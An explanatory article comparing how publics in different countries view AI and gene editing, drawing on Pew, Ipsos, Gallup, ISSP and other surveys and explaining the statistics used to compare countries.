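# Why countries differ in their acceptance of AI and gene editing, and what this means for international AI rules

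## What public acceptance means and how countries are compared

Public acceptance of a technology is how favourably people judge its place in society, as distinct from whether they use it themselves. Researchers measure it mainly with surveys, and several large programmes ask the same questions in dozens of countries. Artificial intelligence (AI) and gene editing have drawn particular attention in this research. Both cross borders easily, so governments have reason to want common rules for them, but the publics those governments answer to may see the same technology quite differently.

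### Gene editing

Gene editing, also called genome editing, means making targeted changes to the DNA of a person, animal or plant. The best-known tool, CRISPR/Cas9, dates from 2012. It uses a guide molecule that matches a chosen stretch of DNA and a protein, Cas9, that cuts the DNA there. When the cell repairs the cut, genetic material can be lost, or scientists can add or replace some. A newer variant, base editing, cuts only one of the two DNA strands and swaps a single base pair, one of roughly three billion in the human genome. Both methods can also make unintended changes elsewhere in the DNA.

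Genetically modified (GM) food predates gene editing. It comes from organisms whose DNA scientists altered by laboratory methods, usually by adding genes. Pollsters have asked about GM food since the 1990s, so the record of public opinion on it is much longer than on gene editing.

In human medicine, it matters greatly which cells scientists edit. NHGRI, the US government's genome research institute, distinguishes somatic therapies, which change non-reproductive cells and affect only the person treated, from germline therapies, which also change reproductive cells such as eggs and sperm, so later generations inherit the change.

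Casgevy, a treatment for the inherited blood disorder sickle cell disease, is somatic, meaning that it doesn't change the patient's eggs or sperm. A treated patient can therefore still pass the disease-causing mutation to a child. Doctors collect the patient's blood stem cells, and a laboratory edits them with CRISPR/Cas9. The patient has a harsh preparatory treatment and then receives the edited cells in a single infusion. The cells settle in the bone marrow and raise fetal haemoglobin, a form of the oxygen-carrying protein that keeps red blood cells from bending into the sickle shape. In July 2026 the FDA, the US drug regulator, extended its approval from patients aged 12 and over to children as young as two.

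In heritable gene editing, scientists edit an embryo, egg or sperm, and if a child results, every later generation may carry the edit. In at least one case, children have been born from edited embryos. In 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of two girls whose genes he said he had edited when they were embryos, and a court later revealed a third child. According to Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology's future uses*, He Jiankui spent three years in prison and paid a fine of three million yuan.

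A third activity is editing embryos that nobody will ever implant, which news reports easily confuse with editing embryos to make a baby. *Human genome editing*, an overview from the World Health Organization, lists it separately as the editing of germline cells "not for reproduction". In June 2026 a team led by the University of Cambridge reported using base editing to switch off a gene called NANOG in donated human embryos to learn what the gene does. The embryos lived in the laboratory for at most six and a half days, and UK law would not allow anyone to start a pregnancy with one.

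Many countries' laws are also stricter about using genetically modified embryos to start a pregnancy than about using them in laboratory research, though this varies. In *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*, Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues (2020) examined 106 countries and found that 96 had relevant policies. Of these, 75 prohibited starting a pregnancy with a genetically modified embryo (five of them with exceptions), and none explicitly permitted it. Most of the 96 had no specific policy on laboratory research with such embryos, while 23 prohibited it and 11 explicitly allowed it.

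Respondents can therefore interpret a survey question that mentions only "gene editing" in different ways. One may think of curing a sick child, another of parents ordering a taller one. Careful questionnaires specify both the type of cell being edited and the purpose. The purpose matters because critics of germline therapy have long worried that it would lead to enhancement, meaning changes unrelated to disease in traits such as height or athletic ability.

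### What people picture when they hear "artificial intelligence"

AI uses don't divide as clearly as gene editing does between editing a patient's blood cells and editing an embryo. The term "AI" covers computer systems that perform tasks people associate with human intelligence, most of which now use rules learned from data. These include programs that flag suspicious shadows on scans, sort job applications, or write software through a chatbot. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes and observed that people encounter AI as many overlapping applications, and their attitudes vary with the application. Even so, the largest group of studies in the review, numbering 99, dealt with AI in general.

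In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) studied how Americans picture AI. Between May 2023 and August 2024, they asked people to complete the sentence "AI is like ..." and collected 11,790 usable answers. A computer program grouped answers of similar meaning, and the researchers merged the groups by hand into 20 dominant metaphors, including a tool, a brain, a god and a thief. People who compared AI to a brain or a god tended to trust it more and be more willing to adopt it, while those who compared it to a thief tended to be less trusting and less willing. Two respondents who give opposite answers to a general question may therefore disagree about AI, or they may be judging different things. The study covers only one country, and people in Jakarta or Lagos might not produce the same list. It also predates the AI agents that now carry out long tasks on their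 own.

*Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) raises the possibility that people who object to AI making decisions are imagining a far more autonomous, general intelligence that does not exist yet, rather than the statistical systems now in wide use. It recommends that researchers vary the definition of AI they give respondents and measure how much the answers change. The large international surveys mostly give a short definition or none.

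### Three things called acceptance

Even when people understand the technology, "Do you accept it?" can mean three things. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) uses Koenig's (2025) distinction between user acceptance, delegation acceptance and societal adoption acceptance.

User acceptance is the willingness to use a technology oneself. Most of the older research is about user acceptance and typically uses the Technology Acceptance Model, which Fred Davis proposed in 1989. According to this model, people intend to use a tool if they find it useful and easy to use. The model suits a translation program well, because the user works with it directly and can judge the result.

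Delegation acceptance is the willingness to let a system decide. The person affected may never use the system herself, as when a bank uses it to score her loan application or a tax office uses it to pick returns for inspection. She cannot see whose interests it serves, so ease of use hardly matters to her. Her acceptance depends on whether she trusts the system and the organisation behind it, whether anyone can explain the decision, and whether a human can correct it.

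Societal adoption acceptance is the judgement that a technology is good for society as it spreads. It covers effects on other people, such as lost jobs, cheaper medicine, or false news before an election, including effects that will never reach the survey respondent.

Whether a person accepts AI can depend on what she is asked. She may use a chatbot every day, but object to an algorithm ruling on her mortgage and expect AI to damage the labour market her children will enter. Studies also define "acceptance" differently. Biały and colleagues use the word only for willingness to use AI and call evaluations of it "attitudes", so a headline about acceptance in one study may describe something that another study did not measure.

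The first and third kinds also apply to gene editing. A person can want a treatment for herself, or eat GM maize, and separately believe that gene editing is good or bad for society. The second kind fits less well because an edited gene makes no decisions, although people do delegate decisions about which edits to allow to doctors and regulators.

The large international surveys mostly measure the third kind. The World Values Survey question on AI is whether it is good or bad for humanity. Flanders and Nungsari point out that this invites a broad moral and political judgement, not a judgement of any particular system. They also avoid calling the answers "support" and "opposition", a practice worth following because someone who thinks AI is good for humanity may still want strict laws for it.

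Ipsos, a market research company, mixes the kinds somewhat. It asks people whether they agree that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, which is close to a societal judgement, though the wording suggests consumer goods. It also asks whether such products make them nervous or excited, which is about their own feelings. These questions do not cover use or delegation. The University of Melbourne surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries about both, asking about using AI at work and relying on its output to inform decisions, as described in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

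### The survey programmes

Six programmes supply most of the international comparisons. They differ in whom they reach, which affects the results, and in how often they return.

The Pew Research Center, a non-partisan research organisation in Washington, surveys adults in around two dozen countries each spring (25 in 2025), sampling roughly 1,000 or more people in each. Its interviewers mostly telephone people in rich countries and visit them in poorer ones.

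Ipsos has run its AI Monitor every year since 2022, using online panels in most countries. The 2025 survey, conducted from 21 March to 4 April, covered 23,216 adults in 30 countries, an average of about 770 per country. The set of countries has changed over the years, as Stanford HAI notes, so a change in the "global" figure can partly reflect a change in which countries were surveyed.

The European Union has run its Eurobarometer opinion survey since the 1970s. Interviewers speak to about 1,000 people aged 15 and over in each member state, and fewer in the smallest ones. Standard rounds take place twice a year, while special rounds on subjects such as science and technology follow no fixed schedule.

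Gallup, an American polling company, has run its World Poll since 2005. It interviews about 1,000 people aged 15 and over, by telephone or in person, in each of more than 140 countries, most of them every year. Sponsors can add questions, and the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British charity, has used the poll to ask whether AI will mostly help or mostly harm people in the respondent's country over the next 20 years.

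The World Values Survey is a network of social scientists that began work in 1981 and conducts surveys in waves about five years apart. National teams interview a representative sample of adults, usually face to face and usually at least 1,200 per country. The long questionnaire covers religion, politics, family and work, so researchers can compare a person's view of AI with their other views. Flanders and Nungsari analysed provisional eighth-wave data from 40,960 respondents in 24 country samples, with fieldwork starting in 2024 or 2025.

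The International Social Survey Programme is a group of research institutes in more than 40 countries. Each year they ask a random sample of adults in each country the same questions on one topic, and they repeat each topic about every ten years. In the environment survey, they ask how dangerous people think genetically modified crops are.

Sampling limits how precisely countries can be ranked. With a random sample of 1,000 people, a result near 50% has a margin of error of about three percentage points either way, and the gap between two such countries has to exceed about four points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Online panels are not random samples, and in poorer countries they tend to reach people who are younger, more urban and better educated than the general population, so their errors can be larger than these margins.

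### Averages, medians and correlations

A country average is the share of a country's respondents who give a certain answer, or their mean score on a scale. The share depends on whether people with no opinion are included. If 500 people out of 1,000 are favourable, 300 are unfavourable and 200 have no view, the favourable share is 50% of everyone and 62.5% of those with an opinion. Flanders and Nungsari use the second method, leaving out people who answered "don't know" or had not heard of AI.

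The table shows five invented countries. For each, it gives the share of people who live in cities and the share who view a technology favourably, both overall and separately for urban and rural residents.

| Country | Live in cities | Favourable, all | Favourable, city dwellers | Favourable, country dwellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 80% | 86% | 76% |
| B | 50% | 60% | 65% | 55% |
| C | 60% | 50% | 54% | 44% |
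| D | 70% | 45% | 48% | 38% |
| E | 80% | 40% | 42% | 32% |

The median is the middle value when countries are ranked, here country C's 50%. The mean is 55%, because country A's high figure raises it. Pew usually reports medians, so in a survey of 25 countries it gives the figure for the thirteenth. The median ignores population size, so it can differ from the share of all people who are favourable. If country A had a billion inhabitants and the others ten million each, nearly 80% of people in these countries would be favourable, but the median would still be 50%.

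A correlation between country averages measures how closely two national figures move together, on a scale from −1 to +1. It is calculated by multiplying each country's distances from the two means (here 60% for city living and 55% for favourable views), adding up the products, and dividing the total by a measure of how widely the two figures spread. In this example the total is −950 and the measure of spread is 1,000, so the correlation is −0.95, meaning that more urban countries tend to have less favourable views. Real correlations are weaker and rest on few countries. Among 24 countries with no true relationship between the figures, chance alone would produce a correlation stronger than 0.4 in either direction about one time in twenty. Even a strong correlation doesn't show that city living affects people's views, because urban countries also tend to be richer and older.

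The last two columns show that in all five countries, people in cities are more favourable than people in rural areas. Someone who saw only the national figures might wrongly conclude that living in a city makes people less favourable to the technology. Inferring how individuals differ from how country averages differ is called the ecological fallacy ("ecological" here just means "about groups"). The reverse inference fails too, because the urban-rural difference would suggest that country E has the most favourable public, when it has the least favourable.

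Such reversals also occur in real data. In 1950 the sociologist William Robinson used US census data to show that states with more immigrants had higher literacy, although immigrants were less likely to be literate than people born in the country. This was because immigrants had settled in states where literacy was already high. Country figures and individual answers can also show different patterns for religion.

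To address this, Flanders and Nungsari compare people with others in their own country. In their main regressions, they measure each respondent's values as a distance from the national average, so a Swede counts as religious if they are more religious than the average Swede. They then use these measures to examine who views AI favourably.

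## How far countries differ in their views of AI

Flanders and Nungsari deliberately leave out the differences between countries by comparing respondents with their compatriots. Those differences are large. In Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), the latest round of the company's AI Monitor, 83% of respondents in China said that products and services using AI make them excited, compared with 26% in Canada.

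### Excitement and nervousness

Ipsos published these results in June 2026 from a survey of 23,532 adults in 32 countries, an average of roughly 735 per country. It asks about excitement and nervousness separately, and finds that many respondents report both. On average across the countries, the two feelings are now almost equally common.

Nervousness about AI varies less between countries than excitement does. It ranges from 30% in Israel to 67% in Canada and Australia, a spread of 37 percentage points, compared with 57 points for excitement. Few Canadians are excited and most are nervous, but large shares of Indians report each feeling. A single scale from "against AI" to "for AI" would put India near the middle, next to any country whose people have no strong feelings about AI.

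People in Asia and Latin America are generally more likely to be excited about AI and to think it has more benefits than drawbacks, while people in Europe and North America are more likely to be nervous. Three Southeast Asian countries, Thailand, Indonesia and Malaysia, were among the most excited in the 2025 survey round, according to Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026) reports that more than 80% of respondents in those three countries and Singapore expected AI to change their lives profoundly within three to five years. In these countries, expecting profound change seems to go together with welcoming it.

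### Concern weighed against excitement

The Pew Research Center instead asks people whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. Respondents have to weigh the two feelings against each other, so those who feel both strongly are likely to choose the middle answer.

Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) covers 25 countries, surveyed in spring 2025. A median of 34% of people were more concerned than excited about AI, 42% were equally concerned and excited, and 16% were more excited than concerned. The share who were more concerned was highest in the US and Italy, at 50% each, and close to half in Australia, Brazil and Greece. It was lowest in South Korea, at 16%, and India, at 19%, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025).

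South Koreans are much less likely than Americans to be mainly worried about AI (only 16% are), but most of them are not mainly excited either. Pew Research Center found no country in which more than three in ten people were mainly excited, so at least 54% of South Koreans must have chosen the middle answer or given no answer. In 2026, South Koreans and Australians were also the most likely to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs.

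Brazil is harder to classify, because Ipsos describes Latin Americans as more positive than average, yet Brazil is among the most concerned countries in Pew's survey. The difference may partly reflect who answers the surveys. Pew found that concern outweighs excitement especially often among women, older adults, infrequent internet users and less educated people. Ipsos' online panels in middle-income countries lean towards the young and well educated, so they may make those countries look more enthusiastic than they are.

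Pew asked the question again in 2026, this time in 37 countries. It surveyed more than 50,000 people between February and June, according to The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026). The median share of people more concerned than excited was 37%, and the median for the middle answer was 41%. Israel was the only country where more people were mainly excited than mainly concerned, according to TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026). Israelis are also the least nervous public in the Ipsos survey, so Israel stands out in two surveys that used different questions and different ways of finding respondents.

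The rise in the median from 34% to 37% is weak evidence of a worldwide trend, because the second figure covers a larger set of countries. Pew's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) more carefully reports growing concern "in some places". Concern is especially widespread in high-income countries.

Gallup published a survey of 37 countries in the same month, September 2026. In 34 of them, more adults expressed positive feelings about AI than negative ones, according to *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026). Pew, however, found more concern than excitement in nearly every country it surveyed. The different wording of the two surveys probably explains much of this difference.

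The two organisations agree more closely on which publics worry most. Gallup's *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports high levels of worry in Western countries. A June 2026 poll by the company Public First also found the most pessimism in advanced economies, according to GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern*. These surveys are therefore more reliable on which publics worry more than on whether the world as a whole is for or against AI.

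### How views have changed since 2021

The longest series with nearly constant wording comes from the United States, where Pew Research Center has asked its question every year since 2021. Pew's figures below exclude people who gave no answer, so the rows do not always add up to 100%.

| Year | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
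| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Concern rose from 37% to 52%, and 14 points of that increase came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Over the same period, the middle group shrank by ten points and the excited group by five. The figures have barely changed since then, although AI systems have become far more capable.

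Roser (2026) points out that in 2021 Pew asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and gave a short definition first. The change from that wording can't explain the jump, which came later. Roser's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* also compares five random-sample US surveys from 2026. In every one, more Americans were negative about AI than positive. When Ipsos asked Americans in October 2026 whether AI was good or bad for society, 17% answered "extremely bad" and 2% "extremely good". The US's place among the more worried countries therefore doesn't depend on Pew's wording.

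In Ipsos surveys, the average share of people who said AI products made them nervous rose from 39% in 2022 (according to Stanford HAI) to 52% in 2023. Ipsos (2024) found an increase in every country for which it could compare the two years, so the rise did not come from adding countries where people were more nervous. The average was 50% in 2024 and 53% in 2025, and Ipsos reports that attitudes in 2026 had still not shifted much since 2023.

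Ipsos links the jump to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. The timing fits, and two survey programmes with different methods recorded the change, but neither asked people why their views had changed. As nervousness rose between 2024 and 2025, the average share of people who thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks also rose, from 55% to 59%.

Because so much of the change happened in one short period, survey dates affect comparisons between countries. A country surveyed in 2022 and another surveyed in 2024 could differ by ten points or more even if their publics held the same views as each other in both years.

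### Three uses of AI in 29 countries

All the questions so far treat AI as one thing. The International Social Survey Programme instead asked about particular uses in its first set of questions on digital life. Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro (2026), in *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence*, analysed the answers of roughly 42,000 adults in 29 countries. They looked at three questions:

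- how worried people are that machines, computer programs and AI will take over many human jobs in the next ten years, on a five-point scale;
- how comfortable they would be riding in a driverless car, from 0 to 10;
- how comfortable they would be having a robot perform a medical operation on them, also from 0 to 10.

For the jobs question, the researchers counted people as worried if they said they were "very" or "somewhat" worried. For the other two questions, they counted scores from 0 to 3 as uncomfortable, 4 to 6 as in between and 7 to 10 as comfortable.

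On average across the countries, about 60% of people were worried about jobs, 57% were uncomfortable with riding in a driverless car and about half were uncomfortable with a robot operating on them. The first question is about society, while the other two are about trusting a machine with one's own safety. Both individuals and whole countries can be relaxed about one and not the other. Americans were more worried than average about jobs (68%) and more uncomfortable than average with driverless cars, but close to average on robotic surgery.

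Some countries leaned the same way across questions. Concern was highest in the Philippines on all three questions. People in Japan and South Korea were more comfortable than most with both driverless cars and robotic surgery, which fits the low concern Pew found in South Korea.

The share of respondents worried about jobs ranged from about 43% in Finland, near the bottom, to about 82% in the Philippines. With an average of more than 1,400 respondents per country, chance can't produce a gap that large. But it can easily change the order of the many countries near the middle, and Bautista and colleagues warn against ranking those countries on small differences.

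Views also differ widely within Europe. People in Finland and Lithuania were among the least worried about jobs in the 29 countries, while Greeks were among the most worried. In Pew's 2025 survey, about half of Greeks were more concerned than excited about AI, one of the highest shares of any country surveyed. Europeans are nervous about AI on average, but that description fits some countries much better than others.

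The survey's national teams collected their data at different times between late 2022 and early 2026. Worry about AI rose sharply elsewhere during part of that period, so some of the differences between countries may reflect when people were surveyed. The survey also covers mostly European countries (19 of 29), and only India, the Philippines and South Africa are middle-income. It leaves out China, Indonesia and all of Latin America, which include several of the places where Ipsos finds the most excitement about AI.

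### How a small share fits large national gaps

Bautista and colleagues also calculated the between-country share of variation, which is how much of the variation in people's answers is due to the country they live in. For the three questions, it was only about 5 to 7%. More than 93% of the variation was among people living in the same country. This is compatible with the gap between 43% in Finland and 82% in the Philippines.

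The researchers used a statistical model that sorts people into two groups, such as worried and not worried, and gives each country its own level of worry. Statisticians call it a "null" model because it contains no other information about the respondents. The model uses log odds instead of percentages. If 60% of people are worried and 40% are not, the odds are 60/40, or 1.5, and the log odds are the natural logarithm of 1.5, about 0.405. A country where half the people are worried has log odds of zero.

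The country variance measures how widely the countries' log odds spread around their average. The between-country share is then:

between-country share = country variance / (country variance + 3.29)

The number 3.29 represents the variation among people within a country. Because a yes-or-no answer doesn't show how worried someone is, the model includes an underlying degree of worry for each person, who answers "worried" when it passes a certain point. People in a country are assumed to vary around their national average according to the logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped and has a variance of π²/3, or about 3.29. The researchers didn't measure this value, which is fixed in the model and the same for every question.

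Suppose the between-country share is 6% and 60% of people in the average country are worried. The country variance is then 0.06 × 3.29 / 0.94 = 0.21, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.458. A country two standard deviations below the average has log odds of 0.405 − 0.917 = −0.511, or 37.5% of people worried. A country two standard deviations above has log odds of 0.405 + 0.917 = 1.322, or 79% worried. If the countries' log odds are normally distributed, about 95% of countries lie between these two points.

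A share of 6% is therefore what one would expect from national figures like those in the survey. On this scale, Finland is about one and a half standard deviations below the average and the Philippines nearly two and a half above it. For the share to reach 20%, the countries would have to be much further apart, with national figures of about 20% for Finland and 90% for the Philippines.

The share is small because people in the same country disagree so much. A randomly chosen Finn and Filipino would give the same answer to the jobs question about 46% of the time, compared with only about 51% for two Finns. Where someone lives is therefore a poor guide to what they think. But the two countries' governments face very different publics. A minority of people in Finland are worried, compared with more than four-fifths in the Philippines.

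Personal characteristics such as age or education explain only part of the other 93% or more. The rest includes anything else that makes two people in the same country answer differently, such as a misread question or a passing mood. Such accidents largely cancel out in a national average, but they remain in individual answers and so make the country's share look smaller. Some well-known divisions within countries are also small compared with the gaps between countries. In Pew's 2026 survey of Americans, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI. That seven-point difference is about a fifth of the gap that Pew found between the US and South Korea in 2025.

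The formula also allows a rough comparison with the other surveys. If national log odds follow a normal distribution, the highest and lowest of about 30 countries will usually be about four standard deviations apart. Dividing the observed range by four therefore estimates the standard deviation, and squaring that gives the country variance. The last column of the table shows the result.

| Answer | Countries | Low end | High end | Estimated between-country share |
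|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI products make me excited (Ipsos, 2026) | 32 | Canada, 26% | China, 83% | 12% |
| AI products make me nervous (Ipsos, 2026) | 32 | Israel, 30% | Canada and Australia, 67% | 4% |
| More concerned than excited (Pew Research Center, 2025) | 25 | South Korea, 16% | US and Italy, 50% | 5% |
| Worried that AI will take many jobs (Bautista and colleagues) | 29 | Finland, 43% | Philippines, 82% | 6% |

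For the jobs question, the estimate falls within the 5 to 7% that Bautista and colleagues obtained from the full data, which suggests that the shortcut works reasonably well. The estimates for nervousness and concern are similar. The estimate for excitement is about twice the one for jobs, but this depends heavily on China. If China's excitement figure had been 70% instead of 83%, the estimate would be 6%, in line with the other questions.

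## How far countries differ in their views of gene editing

Surveys on gene editing are fewer and older than surveys on AI. The widest comparison is the Pew Research Center's International Science Survey, for which interviewers questioned people in 20 places between October 2019 and March 2020. This was about a year after He Jiankui announced the birth of two gene-edited girls, but well before ChatGPT appeared and before regulators approved the first CRISPR treatment in late 2023. The same people also answered a question about AI, so the survey can show whether countries that welcome one technology also welcome the other.

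### Pew's survey of 20 publics

Pew surveyed 20 places, which it calls "publics": nine in Europe, seven in the Asia-Pacific region, and Russia, the United States, Canada and Brazil. The survey did not cover China or anywhere in Africa or the Middle East. Funk, Tyson and colleagues (2020), in *Biotechnology Research Viewed With Caution Globally*, report that each sample represented adults aged 18 and over. Interviewers visited people in Russia, Poland, the Czech Republic, India and Brazil and telephoned them everywhere else. Courthouse News puts the total at more than 32,000 interviews, or about 1,600 per public.

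A median of 63% called scientific research on "gene editing to change people's genetic characteristics" a misuse of technology, while 30% called it appropriate. Views on changing a baby's genetic characteristics depended heavily on the purpose. A median of 70% thought it appropriate to treat a serious disease the baby would have at birth, 60% to reduce the risk of a serious disease later in life, and 14% to make the baby more intelligent.

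Respondents were wary of only some reproductive science. A median of 73% approved of research on new technologies to help women get pregnant, while 66% called research on cloning animals a misuse of technology.

The table shows the share of people in each public who answered "appropriate" to each of the four gene-editing questions in Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire International Science Survey 2019-2020* (2020). The last column shows the share who said AI had mostly been a good thing for society, from *Science and Scientists Held in High Esteem Across Global Publics* (Funk, Tyson and colleagues, 2020).

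| Public | Gene-editing research | Treat a disease at birth | Lower later risk | Raise intelligence | AI good for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 56% | 74% | 72% | 64% | 67% |
| South Korea | 47% | 67% | 58% | 15% | 69% |
| Taiwan | 44% | 78% | 72% | 31% | 66% |
| Singapore | 38% | 68% | 61% | 29% | 72% |
| United Kingdom | 34% | 75% | 69% | 12% | 46% |
| Spain | 32% | 88% | 77% | 16% | 60% |
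| Australia | 31% | 75% | 67% | 11% | 49% |
| Netherlands | 31% | 73% | 59% | 9% | 48% |
| Canada | 30% | 69% | 60% | 12% | 46% |
| Russia | 30% | 62% | 53% | 18% | 52% |
| Malaysia | 29% | 63% | 59% | 44% | 53% |
| Sweden | 29% | 65% | 57% | 10% | 60% |
| United States | 29% | 66% | 57% | 17% | 47% |
| Germany | 28% | 70% | 49% | 9% | 47% |
| Japan | 26% | 57% | 47% | 8% | 65% |
| Brazil | 25% | 73% | 67% | 27% | 53% |
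| Poland | 22% | 62% | 52% | 14% | 38% |
| Czech Republic | 21% | 58% | 49% | 11% | 43% |
| Italy | 21% | 80% | 68% | 13% | 57% |
| France | 16% | 78% | 61% | 11% | 37% |

India was the only place where a majority of respondents, 56%, approved of gene editing research. That percentage is of all Indian respondents, including the fifth who gave no answer, the highest share anywhere. South Koreans and Taiwanese were almost evenly split, and Singaporeans leaned against the research. In each of the other 16 places surveyed, a majority called it a misuse, and the largest majority was in France, at 75%.

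Yet the French, like the Italians, were also among the most willing to edit a baby's genes to treat a disease. Majorities everywhere surveyed approved, from 57% in Japan to 88% in Spain. Support was lower everywhere for editing to reduce a baby's risk of disease later in life, by 21 percentage points in Germany but only two in India.

Countries differ far more over using gene editing to raise intelligence. Nearly two-thirds of Indians approved, as did 44% of Malaysians and between 27% and 31% of people in Taiwan, Singapore and Brazil. In each of the other 15 places surveyed, at most 18% approved. Approval in Spain was 72 percentage points higher for treating disease than for raising intelligence, while in India the gap was ten points.

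Puzzlingly, far more people in Malaysia approved of making a baby more intelligent than of gene-editing research. Low approval of research therefore doesn't always mean that people reject what it might lead to. In longer interviews in Malaysia and Singapore, which Funk and colleagues also describe, many people liked the idea of treating serious disease, but some feared that parents would make their children look Western, with blond hair and blue eyes.

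Applying the formula for the between-country share of variation to all 20 publics gives about 6% for research, 5% for treating disease and 4% for lowering risk. Bautista and colleagues' three questions about AI gave 5 to 7%, so countries differ about as much over most uses of gene editing as they do over AI. For raising intelligence, the share is about 15%, or 10% without India.

As with AI, most of the disagreement is among people in the same country. Age accounts for some of it. In nearly all the publics surveyed, people at or below the median age were more likely than older people to approve of gene-editing research. The gap was widest in Sweden, where 38% of the younger group and 19% of the older group approved. That is about as large as the gap between Singapore, where 38% approved, and France, where the share was close to 19%.

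### What the word "baby" leaves open

The Center for Genetics and Society, a Californian group critical of heritable gene editing, soon challenged the high approval for treating disease. It argues in *A Misleading Poll on Human Genetic Technologies* that the survey never told respondents whether it meant treating a living child or editing an embryo. The phrase "would have at birth" implies an edit to an embryo or fetus, but someone listening on the telephone could easily picture a sick newborn and a treatment that later generations would not inherit. The group believes that a clear distinction would have changed the results substantially.

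The group also objects that the survey left out alternatives to editing. Couples who risk passing on a serious genetic disease can often have doctors test embryos created by in vitro fertilisation and implant an unaffected one, and people who know this may see less need for editing. Finally, the group sees a contradiction in the results, since most respondents called the research a misuse of technology and most also approved of using it on babies.

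This last complaint is the weakest. The research question is about changing people's genes for no stated reason, while the later question is about treating a serious disease. Someone can consistently distrust an open-ended project to alter human beings and still want a cure for a sick child. The later question's wording also has advantages. It is short, it avoids terms such as "germline" that many people don't know, and it places the disease at birth, which suggests to a careful listener that the edit happens earlier. Interviewers also asked all 20 publics the same question, so an ambiguity that raised approval everywhere would distort comparisons between countries less than it would distort the median of 70%.

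An earlier American survey partly tests whether the word "baby" on its own misled many people into thinking of a newborn. *Public Views of Gene Editing for Babies* (Funk and Hefferon, 2018) reported that 72% of Americans thought it appropriate to change an "unborn baby's" genetic characteristics to treat a serious disease. The later survey dropped the word "unborn", so approval should have been higher if many people had been misled, but it was lower, at 66%. The comparison is rough because the samples differed and the alternative answer in 2018 was that such editing takes technology "too far". The 2018 survey also found that Americans' views depended on whether the work would involve testing on human embryos, which supports the critics' argument that embryos matter to people.

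Better evidence comes from Switzerland, where a survey in autumn 2023 asked separately about editing patients and editing embryos. *Views of the Swiss public towards gene editing* (Ormond, Kijewski and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,855 responses. For editing that affects only the patient, 76% agreed with curing life-threatening diseases and 70% with curing debilitating ones, but only 9% with improving mental abilities and 6% with improving physical ones. In every scenario, fewer people agreed when the edit was to an embryo. The critics are therefore probably right that Pew's figures overstate support for heritable editing. But Swiss respondents who favoured medical editing for patients also tended to favour it for embryos. This makes it more likely that the differences Pew found between countries such as Spain and Japan are real, even if respondents were unsure exactly what they were approving.

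Newer surveys on human gene editing mostly cover a single country, and many have unrepresentative samples. *Public acceptance of genome editing in Saudi Arabia* (2026) concludes that the prospect of treatment drives acceptance there, as it does elsewhere, but its online sample contained too many women, young adults and highly educated people. Even a survey with participants in 67 countries is of little help in comparing countries. It had only 1,537 respondents, an average of 23 per country, and 87% of them were white and came mainly from the United States, Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom, according to *The Public Perception of the #GeneEditedBabies Event Across Multiple Social Media Platforms*.

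### Food, crops and farm animals

The pattern across countries is different for genetically modified food. Pew asked people in the same 20 publics whether such food is generally safe to eat. Funk and colleagues report that a median of 48% said it was unsafe, 13% said it was safe, and 37% said they didn't know enough to judge. Russians were the most likely to call it unsafe (70%), followed by Poles (67%). In Australia, 31% said it was safe and 31% said it was unsafe.

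The Indian and South Korean publics were the most favourable to gene-editing research, but they were among those wary of GM food, which 58% of Indians and 57% of South Koreans called unsafe. Their answers may reflect concern about food safety in general more than concern about genetic modification. Three-quarters of Indians also thought fruit and vegetables grown with pesticides were unsafe, and 59% of South Koreans distrusted artificial preservatives. Poles and Russians were similarly suspicious of GM food, pesticides and preservatives.

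Europe has the longest record of surveys on this subject. The European Union ran seven surveys on biotechnology between 1991 and 2010, all before CRISPR (Eurobarometer, *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2010*). In the 2005 survey, 52% of respondents believed that biotechnology would improve their quality of life. The European Commission's *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2005* (2006) found that most Europeans supported industrial uses and medical uses with clear health benefits, but were still sceptical about agricultural uses. Pincock's *More Europeans back biotech* described opposition to agricultural biotechnology as widespread in all but a few countries. These results are old, but they show that Europeans distinguished between medicine and food long before surveys asked them about editing babies. Much of the other research is equally old. *What do people think about genetic engineering?*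 (Ramos, Almeida and Olsson, 2023) reviewed 53 publications on attitudes to genetic modification in humans and animals, of which 30 date from 2012 or earlier.

More recent studies compare how people view particular edits. The review *Towards social acceptability of genome-edited plants in industrialised countries?* (2022) describes a study that asked 3,698 people in Austria, Canada, Germany, Italy and the United States about five hypothetical edits. Respondents found HIV resistance in humans the most acceptable, followed by mildew resistance in wheat, virus resistance in pigs, allergen-free milk from cows and, last, more muscle in cattle. People evidently don't reject all edits to humans, and a health benefit seems to matter more to them than which species is edited. Four of the five edits offered such a benefit in a broad sense.

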